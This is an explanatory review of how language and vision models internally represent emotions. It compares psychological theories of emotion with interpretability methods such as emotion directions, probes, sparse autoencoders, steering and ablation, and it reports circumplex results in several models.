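# How neural networks internally represent human emotions and mental states

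## What do the theories of emotion say, and what would each predict inside a network?

Neural networks that learn from text and images develop internal patterns that correspond to emotions, beliefs and other states of mind, though nobody designs them to. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of human writing, much of it about people who are frightened, in love or mistaken about something. A vision model learns from pictures, often with captions. Researchers can record the numbers inside such a network while it runs and look for patterns that track a feeling or a belief. To know what to look for, they need a theory of emotion, and psychology has several that disagree. Finding a pattern that represents an emotion does not show whether the network feels anything.

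Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My job interview is tomorrow." The message contains no emotion word, but most readers would infer a feeling (nervousness, perhaps with some hope), a belief (that the interview will take place and that it matters) and an intention (to prepare tonight, possibly with the chatbot's help). Any of these inferences could be wrong. For example, someone with a better offer in hand might find the interview a chore. Inferring the belief and the intention takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including beliefs that are false. Theories of emotion deal with the feeling, and they disagree about what "nervous" refers to.

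### What there is to measure inside a network

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer carries out its own learned computation. The list that the network holds at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, a layer does not overwrite the list. It computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

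new activation = old activation + update

The running total is called the *residual stream*. The update also draws on the activations of earlier tokens, so the activation at "tomorrow" can carry information about the interview and about what an interview usually means for the person facing it.

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in that space, also written as a list of numbers. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With only two numbers in each list, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the sum is high for passages about frightened people and low for other passages, the arrow is a candidate for a fear direction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such an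 arrow an emotion vector.

Once researchers have extracted a direction for each of many emotion words, they can analyze the directions much as psychologists analyze ratings. The angle between two directions measures how similar they are. Principal components, the axes along which the directions vary most, show the main differences among the emotions.

### Basic emotions

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, held that evolution shaped a number of separate emotions, each for a recurring task of life, such as meeting a danger or suffering a loss. He argued for six (anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise) and thought contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe might also qualify. He treated each emotion as a family of related states. For example, he and his colleague Wallace Friesen had described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered and drawn-together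 brows, a raised upper eyelid and a tightened muscle in the lips. Ekman called what all members of a family share its theme, which he attributed to evolution. He attributed the variations to learning, temperament and the occasion. Nerves before an interview would presumably be a mild variation on fear, whose universal trigger Ekman took to be physical or psychological harm.

Two of his claims matter most for a network. He denied that the boundaries between emotion families are fuzzy. He also held that each emotion must have a pattern of brain activity that no other mental activity shares, though he conceded that this second claim went "far beyond the data."

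Ekman's best evidence came from faces. People in literate and preliterate cultures largely agreed on which expressions show anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, though people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish surprise from fear. Ekman and his collaborators also found distinct patterns of heart rate, blood flow and similar responses for anger, fear and disgust, first in American laboratories and then among the Minangkabau of Western Sumatra. The main rival claim is that distinct brain patterns for each emotion do not exist. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies in which Kristen Lindquist and colleagues found no brain region that responded consistently and specifically to any one emotion. That result weighs more against a "fear center" than against Ekman, whose theory calls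 for a pattern, which may spread over many regions. The paper also cites later work by Ajay Satpute and colleagues that comes closer to contradicting Ekman directly, because it found that the distributed patterns varied between people and between instances of the same emotion.

### The circumplex and core affect

Ekman once believed that a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant could capture the differences among emotions, but he gave up the idea when he saw his data on faces. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, defended a version with two scales, *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and *arousal* (how activated or calm it is). Emotion words fall around a circle, the circumplex, so an angle is enough to place each one. On a circle of radius one, valence is the cosine of the angle and arousal is the sine. Russell's subjects put "happy" at 7.8°, "excited" at 48.6°,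 "tense" at 92.8° and "sad" at 207.5°. "Tense," the most likely word for the interview candidate, therefore has a valence of about −0.05 and an arousal of almost exactly 1.

Russell tested the circle in four ways with 28 words. In one test, 36 students arranged eight categories of feeling around a ring, and ten produced exactly the order he had predicted. In another, 34 students sorted the words into piles by similarity, and a scaling procedure that does not assume a circle produced nearly the same ring. The procedure's misfit fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, and further dimensions reduced it little. Separate ratings of pleasure and arousal gave a third map, and each of the three maps accounted for 94 to 95 percent of the variance in the others. In the fourth test, 343 students rated how well adjectives described their own feelings that day. The ring appeared again, but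 less clearly. The first two principal components explained 45.8 percent of the variance, and the next three added 13.1 percent. Part of the remaining variance was noise in single-word ratings.

Russell later put these two dimensions inside a larger theory, in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003). He defined *core affect* as the simple feeling, always present to some degree, that blends pleasure or displeasure with activation or sleepiness. An emotional episode begins when a person attributes a change in core affect to something, such as a bear or an interview. Russell doubted that "fear" names a single scientific kind. Someone afraid of falling freezes, someone afraid of a harmless spider squashes it, and someone afraid of a drop in share prices buys bonds. He asked what these cases share, apart from the label, that other states lack.

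Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, concluded that two dimensions are needed to describe affect, based on self-reports, word meanings across many cultures and ratings of faces. How emotions are arranged along those dimensions is less certain. *A comparison of dimensional models of emotion* (2009) tested the circumplex, which arranges emotions in a ring, against a "vector" model, in which feelings spread out from a calm neutral point along one pleasant and one unpleasant arm, so that intense but neutral states hardly exist. The tests used ratings of 30 emotion terms, 30 typical events and 30 personal memories, with a different group of 40 students for each set, and the vector model fit all three sets better. Finding that valence and arousal are a network's two main axes would therefore not show that the network arranges emotions in a ring.

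Russell pointed out that rotating the valence and arousal axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes, one from excitement to depression and the other from distress to contentment, which describe the same circle equally well. The circumplex would therefore still hold if a network's two leading components looked like these rotated axes. The proper test is whether the plane spanned by those components contains valence and arousal.

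### Appraisal

"Afraid" and "angry" are close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and activated. Appraisal theorists focus on how such emotions differ. They think the emotion a person feels is shaped by the pattern of their *appraisals*, which are evaluations of a situation, such as how certain it is, who caused it and whether anyone can control it.

In 1985 Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience on eight proposed kinds of appraisal. The ratings yielded six independent dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, attention, responsibility (one's own or another's) and control by circumstances. Ellsworth and Smith (1988) report in *From Appraisal to Emotion* that pleasantness explained the most variance across the 15 emotions but did little to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. Unpleasant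 emotions differed mainly in agency. People felt guilt or shame when they held themselves responsible, anger when they held someone else responsible, and sadness when impersonal circumstances were in control. Fear stood out for its uncertainty. The interview fits this scheme well, because the outcome is uncertain and depends partly on a stranger.

The theory fits less well when the evidence goes beyond memories of single emotions. When Smith and Ellsworth questioned students just before a midterm exam, a situation much like the eve of an interview, most reported blends of two or more emotions, and the link between fear and uncertainty was weaker than the theory predicted. For the 1988 paper, they reversed the procedure, asking 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant event that they had appraised in a given way and then asking what they had felt. Responsibility and control shifted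 anger, guilt and sadness as predicted, but recalling an uncertain event rather than a certain one did not produce the predicted differences in emotion. There is therefore much stronger evidence that agency distinguishes emotions than that certainty does, and anyone who looks for appraisals in a network should give agency more weight.

Klaus Scherer's component process model adds an order of events. As *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (Zhan, Gu and Fang, 2026) summarizes it, people first evaluate an event's relevance, its implications, their ability to cope with it and how it compares with norms. These evaluations then drive coordinated changes in motivation, body, expression and feeling. The paper borrows an example from a study of reappraisal, the deliberate reinterpretation of a scene. Looking at the same photograph of women crying outside a church, viewers see grief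 if they think the occasion is a funeral and joy if they think it is a wedding.

A rival account accepts that people make these evaluations but separates them from the emotion itself. Russell argued in 1980 that the dimensions researchers sometimes find beyond pleasure and arousal are not part of the emotion, because they describe beliefs about its causes and consequences.

### Constructed emotion

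Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), went further than Russell in breaking down emotion categories. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) summarizes her view that the brain combines core affect with learned emotion concepts to build a particular emotion in context. The same bodily sensation, such as the interview candidate's racing heart, may therefore become anxiety in one situation and excitement in another. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* traces the concepts to a person's own past and to what the person has learned from others, so they are partly cultural.

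The best evidence for Barrett's theory of constructed emotion is mostly negative. According to *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, decades of brain imaging, facial coding and physiological measurement have not found a "fingerprint" for any specific emotion, although the article notes that a meta-analysis by Vytal and Hamann suggests otherwise. Barrett's explanation is that no such fingerprint exists. Edmund Rolls offers a competing theory in which a reward or a punisher produces an emotional state, which supplies the goals for action. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his case and objects that Barrett's emphasis on signals from inside the body is hard to reconcile with the evidence on James and Lange's older theory that emotions are perceptions of bodily change.

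### Twenty-seven categories with gradients between them

Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, tried to measure the structure of reported feeling without assuming in advance that emotions are either categories or dimensions. They collected 2,185 short videos and had 853 people report what they felt while watching some of them. The reports yielded 27 kinds of feeling, far more than Ekman's six or Russell's two dimensions would suggest, but the kinds blended into one another. Cowen and Keltner describe one path from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and another from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. Valence and dominance (the sense of being in control) changed smoothly along such paths.

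The number 27 is less trustworthy than the gradients. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* explains that the analysis began with 34 categories the researchers had chosen beforehand, and that Barrett and colleagues suspect the statistical method favors whatever categories it is given. The paper also compares the study with work by Han and Adolphs to show how much the number of dimensions can depend on the method. Counts of emotions in a network have the same problem, because they will depend on the list of emotion words and on the algorithm that groups them.

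### What each account predicts

None of these psychologists was writing about neural networks, so the predictions below are interpretations of their theories, and a defender of any one theory might want to reword them.

| Account | Prediction inside a network | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions (Ekman) | A few separate clusters or mechanisms; all instances of fear share a core | Smooth transitions between families, or no common core |
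| Circumplex (Russell) | Two leading components that span valence and arousal, with emotions in a ring | Leading components that track something else; arcs of the ring with nothing in them |
| Appraisal (Smith and Ellsworth; Scherer) | Directions for evaluations such as agency and certainty; changing one changes the emotion | Emotion patterns that stay the same when the evaluation changes |
| Constructed emotion (Barrett) | Different patterns for one emotion word in different situations | One pattern per word that works equally well in every situation |
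| Gradients (Cowen and Keltner) | Many dimensions, with continuous paths such as anxiety to fear to horror | Two or three dimensions that suffice, or gaps between categories |

Ekman and Barrett contradict each other. Ekman holds that all instances of fear have something in common that other states lack, while Barrett holds that they need not. Ekman's sharp boundaries between emotions also conflict with the gradients between emotion categories, and with Russell's 1980 finding that subjects spread most emotion words over several neighboring categories.

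The circumplex rules out much less than one might expect. Two components can explain more variance than any others and still leave half of it for clusters, appraisals or anything else, as they did in Russell's own data on feelings. A leading valence axis is probably the easiest result to get from a network, but it is the least informative about which theory is right, because it favors none of them. Pleasantness came first in Smith and Ellsworth's data, core affect is an ingredient of Barrett's account, and Ekman denied only that a pleasantness scale is sufficient.

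Appraisal theory and constructed emotion are harder to distinguish, because both predict that the pattern for "nervous" will differ between an interview and a medical test. A strict appraisal theorist would expect most of that difference to disappear when the two situations match on certainty, agency and control, but Barrett's theory of constructed emotion doesn't predict this.

Researchers often obtain an emotion direction by averaging activations over many passages. An average exists whether or not the passages have anything in common, so finding one is not evidence that the emotion has a common core. To test for a common core, researchers need to measure how widely the individual cases scatter around the average, and check whether a fear direction from stories about predators still detects fear in messages about interviews.

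### What such a test can and cannot show

These are all theories about people, who have bodies and lives that can go well or badly. A network trained on text has learned how people *write* about emotion, and this difference matters more for some of the theories than for others.

The circumplex model's prediction is the easiest to confirm in a language model. Russell offered the circumplex as a model of both feeling and the layman's mental map of feelings, and three of his four tests measured only the map. A language model learns that map from text, so finding emotions arranged in a ring inside one would mostly repeat those three tests. Ekman wrote that there is no reason to expect everyday language to represent the basic emotions perfectly, so he could dismiss a network that lacked clusters for them. A network with clusters would mainly show that writers treat fear and anger as different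 things. Much of the evidence for appraisal theories comes from people describing remembered events, which is close to what a language model is trained on. Ekman worried about such data because people who describe their emotions coldly may idealize them or fall back on stereotypes. A text-trained network can test at most part of the theory of constructed emotion, because it has the learned concepts and the context but none of the bodily signals.

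Using images does not avoid the problem, because a vision model learns from depictions of emotion, and depictions are ambiguous. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) generated pictures of faces from prompts that named the intended emotion, then had people with psychology degrees rate 2,500 of them on 40 emotions. Average agreement between pairs of raters was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this moderate, but it seems low. Raters agreed fairly well on elation and amusement and not at all on interest. If experts cannot identify an emotion from a face, a network trained on labeled faces may be learning labeling conventions.

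Representing an emotion is different from having one. Someone who reads the interview message can represent the writer's nervousness accurately while feeling calm. Parks and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, who distinguishes between emotion states, people's concepts of emotion, and the experiences people report. A direction that tracks fear in a text is evidence of something like the concept of fear.

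Goldenberg and Gross apply this to a 2026 paper in which researchers at Anthropic reported representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the model as having "functional emotions," without claiming that it feels them. They give two reasons for reading the finding as knowledge of emotion concepts instead. The first is that the representations are too consistent, because human emotions vary from one instance to the next. This reason depends on the variability view being right, since Ekman would have expected a consistent pattern in a creature that really was afraid. The second reason, which does not depend on which theory is right, is that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no comparable reorganization of processing in the model.

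## How do researchers find an emotion inside a network?

Researchers began with sentiment, which is coarser than emotion. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network only to predict the next byte of text, and found that a single unit tracked whether the writing was positive or negative. Changing this "sentiment neuron" changed the sentiment of the text the network produced. In 2023 Curt Tigges and colleagues found that transformers represent sentiment along a direction, which draws on many units at once. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) cites both as forerunners of a much larger study of emotion. That study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), extracted 171 directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goldenberg and Gross would rather call these representations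 knowledge of emotion concepts.

### From stories to directions

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless," and had Claude write stories, each about a paragraph long, in which a character feels one of them. They used the same 100 topics for every emotion, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice or a neighbor wanting to install a fence. With 12 stories for each pairing of emotion and topic, a full set has 205,200 stories. Because the topics are the same, their effect on the activations cancels out when researchers compare one emotion with the rest. The prompt, which Hollowell reprints, banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances.

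The researchers then ran the stories through Claude and recorded the residual stream at every layer. Within each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token on, because the emotion may not be apparent before then. They averaged these results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion *e* to get one mean activation, *m*ₑ.

Much of that mean has nothing to do with the particular emotion, since all the stories are English prose about people in some kind of situation. Subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions removes what they share:

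*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − (1/171) Σₖ *m*ₖ

Each emotion's direction therefore depends on which emotions are on the list. The fear direction, for example, points from the average emotional story toward stories about fear, so a different list would shift it.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could still affect the scores, so they added a cleanup step. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, computed the principal components and kept the leading ones, *p*₁ to *p*_K, that together explain 50 percent of the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion direction that lies along those components:

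*d*ₑ = *v*ₑ − Σⱼ (*v*ₑ · *p*ⱼ) *p*ⱼ

To score a new text with activation *a*, researchers compute the dot product *a* · *d*ₑ, which multiplies the matching entries of *a* and *d*ₑ and adds the results. They usually divide by the length of *d*ₑ so that the direction's length doesn't affect the score. Most of the published results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold without the cleanup.

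### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and there are three emotions. Stories about joy have a mean activation of (4, 1), stories about fear (−2, 3) and stories about sadness (−2, −1). The mean of the three is (0, 1), and subtracting it from each gives the directions in the third column below. A new text has an activation of (−1, 4).

| Emotion | Mean activation | Direction | Score of new text | Direction after cleanup | Score after cleanup |
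|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (4, 1) | (4, 0) | −1.00 | (4, 0) | −1.00 |
| Fear | (−2, 3) | (−2, 2) | 3.54 | (−2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Sadness | (−2, −1) | (−2, −2) | −2.12 | (−2, 0) | 1.00 |

For fear, the calculation is (−1 × −2) + (4 × 2) = 10, divided by the direction's length of 2.83, which gives about 3.5. Before the cleanup, the text clearly scores as fearful. Now suppose neutral text varies along the second axis, perhaps because some neutral passages are brisker than others. The cleanup removes that axis. Fear and sadness differed only on that axis, so their directions become identical and the text scores equally on both.

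How much the cleanup removes depends on the model and the neutral text. On Google's Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18 percent of the variance in Hollowell's directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two small Qwen models, where a single component accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in neutral text. The paper measured how well the directions detect emotions by AUROC, the probability that a text with the emotion scores higher than a text without it (0.5 is chance). Removing that component raised the average AUROC over all layers from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one, so the component was evidently a nuisance, unlike the second axis in the example.

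Raw scores on different directions are also hard to compare because the directions have different baselines. In the example, a text at the overall mean, (0, 1), should be equally typical of every emotion, yet it scores 0.71 on fear and −0.71 on sadness. Hollowell had this problem with 12 messages that each suggest one emotion. The right emotion never had the highest raw score. After Hollowell subtracted each direction's average score, the right emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 for every message. Hollowell adopted this correction only after the first test had failed, and therefore treats the improvement as only suggestive.

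### What the directions respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote those 12 messages for their own checks on Claude. One is close to the interview candidate's message: the writer has an interview tomorrow for a dream job and keeps imagining how it could go wrong. The directions generally responded to the messages they were supposed to match, as "nervous" did to this one. All 12 messages also activated the "loving" direction, which the researchers connect with the Assistant's tendency to answer with empathy. They took their measurements just before the Assistant's reply, so a score may reflect the coming reply as well as the user's feelings.

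In another check, they varied the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. The scores changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although the wording barely changed. The directions also scored high on emotional passages in large collections of documents that had not been used in the extraction.

Hollowell used 205,200 new stories written by Claude to extract 171 emotion directions from Gemma, then searched 25 million tokens of other text for the one token on which each direction scored highest. For 90 of the directions, or 52.6 percent, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often. In a like-for-like comparison, the share was 66.0 percent for random directions and 51.5 percent for emotion directions.

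Many of these odd peaks come from one source, a collection of chatbot conversations that replaces people's names with placeholders such as "NAME_1." The score often peaked on the digit in a sentence about that person's feelings. These peaks could be accidents of the format. But Tigges and colleagues found that transformers partly summarize sentiment at punctuation and names, so the network may store emotional information there. Hollowell's test can't distinguish these two explanations.

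Related directions also tended to peak in the same places. Eight of the ten directions in the joy family scored highest on the same digit in the same document. Hollowell also collected the 20 top-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related directions. These 320 passages had only 72 distinct peaks, often on words for bodily sensations such as a racing heart. So the 171 directions do not all detect different things, at least for the most extreme scores.

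Even so, for all 171 directions, the average score was higher on the direction's own stories than on ordinary text. The gap was at least 1.01 standard deviations, with a median of 2.08. Some gap is expected because the directions came from these same stories. On the weakest direction, about 16 percent of ordinary text would score above the average story, if scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve. The weakest directions stood for diffuse distress, such as "troubled" and "upset," while "playful" had a gap of 3.86. These results suggest that, in practice, it is better to score a whole passage than to rely on the single highest-scoring token.

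Banning the emotion word does not keep vocabulary from influencing the directions, because a story about fear can still mention trembling hands. Hollowell measured this effect using the fixed list of numbers that represents each token before the first layer runs. Hollowell made directions from these lists alone and compared the pattern of similarities among them with the pattern deep in the network. The match scored 0.88, where 1 means identical. Arousal was the main exception, since it hardly showed up in the directions made from the lists. Much of what researchers recover from the middle of a network is therefore already in the words of the stories.

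### Trained probes

Instead of subtracting averages, researchers can train a probe on labeled examples. It multiplies the activation *h* by a list of weights *w* and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

probability of the emotion = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here σ is the function that does the conversion, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. *EasySteer* (2025), a paper on a software framework for steering, gives this as the standard form. A trained probe can use any difference that separates the groups of examples, while a difference of averages depends only on where the groups are centered. The probe is therefore more sensitive, but also more likely to learn accidental patterns in the dataset. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe of this kind to detect a character's chronic emotional state. Hollowell recounts that the passages it scored highest in other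 documents had little discernible emotional content, and that the team concluded it had overfitted.

Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes for seven emotions on about 400,000 Reddit utterances. The probes could read the emotions from the hidden layers, and worked best in the middle of the network. They identified the emotions better than the models did when asked to classify the texts. A network can therefore hold information about an emotion that it does not fully use in its answers, so a successful probe does not show what the answers depend on.

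A probe might also have learned to spot emotion words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 vignettes that contain no such words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and across from it are a man's photo and a small urn. Probes on six models separated the vignettes from neutral texts with an AUROC of 1.000. Telling eight emotions apart was harder, with an AUROC 1 to 7 percent lower than on texts with emotion words. The drop was smallest in the larger models. Keeman designed all the vignettes, so the probes might have picked up one writer's habits. However, complex neutral narratives with matched sensory detail and sentence structure scored only 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional ones. Probes evidently detect more than emotion words, though the words help them distinguish between emotions.

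### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of averages can find only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to turn each activation *h* into a much longer list *f* that is mostly zeros, and then to rebuild the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*)
*ĥ* = *W*_dec *f*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is called a feature, and the matching column of *W*_dec is its direction. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it, and their interpretation can be wrong. A feature may represent something they hadn't thought to look for, such as concealment, but there may be no feature for "nervous." *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) uses such features to study what causes a model to infer one emotion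 and not another.

Sparse autoencoders are less useful for controlling a model. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built around 500 concepts, found that even simple baselines steer better. *Position* (2025) argues that the strength of sparse autoencoders is discovering unknown concepts, and it also reports that prompting and finetuning steer better. One reason may be that features are less independent than they look. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), simple probes identified their own concept almost perfectly and performed at chance on unrelated ones, but changing one concept through a feature could disturb others. The researchers attribute the problem to the features, not the probes.

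### Steering and matched removal

Steering tests whether a direction can affect the output. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, the researcher chooses a strength η and adds the direction to the activation at each token of the text:

*h*′ = *h* ± η |*h*| *v* / |*v*|

With η = 0.05, the change is 5 percent as long as the activation. Sofroniew and colleagues sometimes used changes half as long as a typical activation. Their steering affected what Claude did as well as what it wrote. But a change in almost any direction will have some effect, so researchers need to compare their results with the effects of random directions.

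Khan and colleagues built a valence direction from four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions and compared it with 50 random directions. They had two Qwen models label texts as positive or negative, and measured how far steering shifted the log-probability of "positive" relative to "negative." On tweets, in the larger model, the cleaned version of the valence direction shifted this margin by 1.21 at the strongest setting, about twice as much as the most effective random direction (0.59). The version without cleanup shifted it by only 0.28. Without the random directions for comparison, the researchers might have counted both versions as successes.

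Steering shows that a model is sensitive to a direction. It does not show that the model relies on the direction when nobody interferes. For that, removal is a better test. If Claude or Qwen normally uses an emotion direction for some task, ablating it should make performance worse. Khan and colleagues removed the whole space spanned by their eight emotion directions:

*h*′ = *h* − β *Q* *Q*ᵀ *h*

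The columns of *Q* are perpendicular vectors that span the emotion space, and β is the fraction removed. The space has at most seven dimensions because the eight directions, each measured relative to the others' averages, add up to zero.

Fully removing the emotion space (β = 1) lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.33 percentage points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 9.67 in the 3-billion-parameter one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. The comparison is unfair, so this gap is weaker evidence that the models use emotion directions than it seems. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and random directions mostly miss those. In the smaller model, removing the emotion space changed 4.66 percent of the activation's energy (its squared length), against 0.77 percent for the random spaces. In the larger model, the figures were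 8.10 and 0.35 percent.

The researchers therefore reduced β for each tweet until both removals changed the activation by the same amount. The extra loss from removing emotion fell from about nine points to 2.39 in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. The 1.10 figure is less certain because an interval adjusted for all eight comparisons in the study includes zero. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and no effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each test used 600 texts, and the researchers call both analyses exploratory.

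Even the 2.39 points may not be specific to emotion. The emotion space contained 57 to 59 percent of the direction that separates positive tweets from negative ones, while a random space contained about 1 percent or less. Removing emotion therefore also removed much of the sentiment information that the task required. A harder test would compare the emotion space with one extracted from real text for another property, such as formality.

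### How much depends on the recipe?

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), changing the method used to extract emotion directions affected the results far more than changing the model. To compare two sets of directions, Jeong ranked all pairs of emotions by similarity in each set and correlated the rankings. In one comparison, both methods had the model generate emotional text, but they differed in eight details: the number of prompts, the number of samples, whether the model always chose the likeliest next token, the length of the text, the token and the layer that supplied the activations, the chat format, and the baseline subtracted. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Jeong used one fixed method on five model families, the correlations between families were 0.74 to 0.92.

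This finding comes from only two models, and because all eight details changed at once, nobody knows which matters most. Numerical precision may be part of the explanation, because the paper lists one of the two conditions as 8-bit in the text but 16-bit in a figure. Jeong tested precision separately and found correlations of only 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. Rounding from 32 to 16 bits seems harmless, since Hollowell's directions were almost identical at both.

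The results also depend on whether the model reads a story or writes one. In Jeong's earlier *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), writing separated the emotions better than reading in all seven comparable cases. The later paper makes it harder to say which method is better. With precision held fixed, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.091 in Mistral and 0.355 in Llama, and "writing" covers many procedures that produce conflicting results. Wider separation also doesn't prove that a method is accurate, because it could separate emotions for reasons unrelated to emotion.

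Even when the method is fixed, the choice of stories can change the result. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each model. They used 9 stories per emotion, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues had used 1,200. The main axis matched human ratings of valence with either set of stories. The second axis matched ratings of arousal at up to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never above 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model was reading them. Differences in the stories may therefore explain why one paper finds arousal in a network and another does not.

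### Emotion or situation?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) objects that directions found using emotion labels may represent situations rather than emotions. When researchers sort stories by emotion and average the activations, they recover whatever goes along with the label. Desperate characters are usually running out of options, so the "desperate" direction might represent having few options left, and the word "desperate" would fit only because people use it for such situations. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the story settings may partly confound their directions. Peiris considers this a structural flaw of any method that starts from human emotion labels, so better settings would not fix it.

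The shared topics only partly guard against this. They ensure that desperate and calm characters both receive eviction notices, but the calm ones may still have better prospects, because a writer who has to make a tenant calm may well give the tenant a sister with a spare room.

Peiris also points out that the 171 emotion directions can reveal only what lies along them. Emotion scores will miss anything a model represents at right angles to all 171, which might include how reversible an action is or the chance that someone is watching. Peiris proposes measuring both emotion directions and sparse autoencoder features on the same episodes. If features for concealment are strongly active while the emotion scores stay flat, the network is representing something important that the emotion directions do not capture. Anthropic has published both kinds of measurement for its model Claude Mythos Preview,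 but not for the same episodes of concealment.

This cross-check would show whether emotion directions are incomplete, but not that they represent situations instead of emotions. The situational account is also hard to refute, since almost any behavior fits some description of the situation, although Peiris makes a similar complaint about the emotional account. A more direct test would use stories in which the emotion doesn't match the situation, with characters who stay calm when they have no way out and characters who despair when they have several. If the "desperate" direction tracked the despair rather than the lack of options, the objection would be much weaker. An appraisal theorist might still reject the choice between emotion and situation, because appraisal theory holds that how much control a person thinks they have left is part of what makes the feeling despair.

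## Do language models arrange emotions by pleasantness and intensity?

Once researchers have a direction for each emotion, the circumplex is the easiest theory to test. They compute the principal components of the directions and compare each emotion's position along them with people's ratings of how pleasant and intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their 171 directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component explained 26 percent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 percent and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones.

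The human ratings date from 1977, when Russell and Albert Mehrabian had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms, 45 of which are also among the 171. Across those 45 terms, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasure, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal. Squaring these correlations shows that the first component shares about 66 percent of its variation with pleasure, and the second about 44 percent with arousal.

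This result appears to support Russell's model, but the researchers did not find it surprising. They expected that a much simpler model of word meaning might show similar structure, and they treated the result as a sanity check on their directions. The two components account for 41 percent of the variance, slightly less than the 45.8 percent Russell found when students rated their own feelings. Most of the variation among the 171 directions therefore lies outside the circumplex plane.

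### The same axes in other models

Claude had already been trained as an assistant, which might have shaped its representations of emotion. Hollowell therefore used Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained only to predict text. The first two components accounted for 26.7 and 13.4 percent of the variance. Their correlations with the same human ratings were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With only 45 emotions, these correlations are imprecise (the 95 percent intervals are 0.54 to 0.85 and 0.48 to 0.80), so the difference between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could be due to chance.

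Hollowell also checked whether the components were blends of pleasure and arousal, like the axes Russell obtained by rotating his circle 45 degrees, and found that they were not. The first component correlated with arousal at only −0.13, and the second correlated with pleasure at −0.02.

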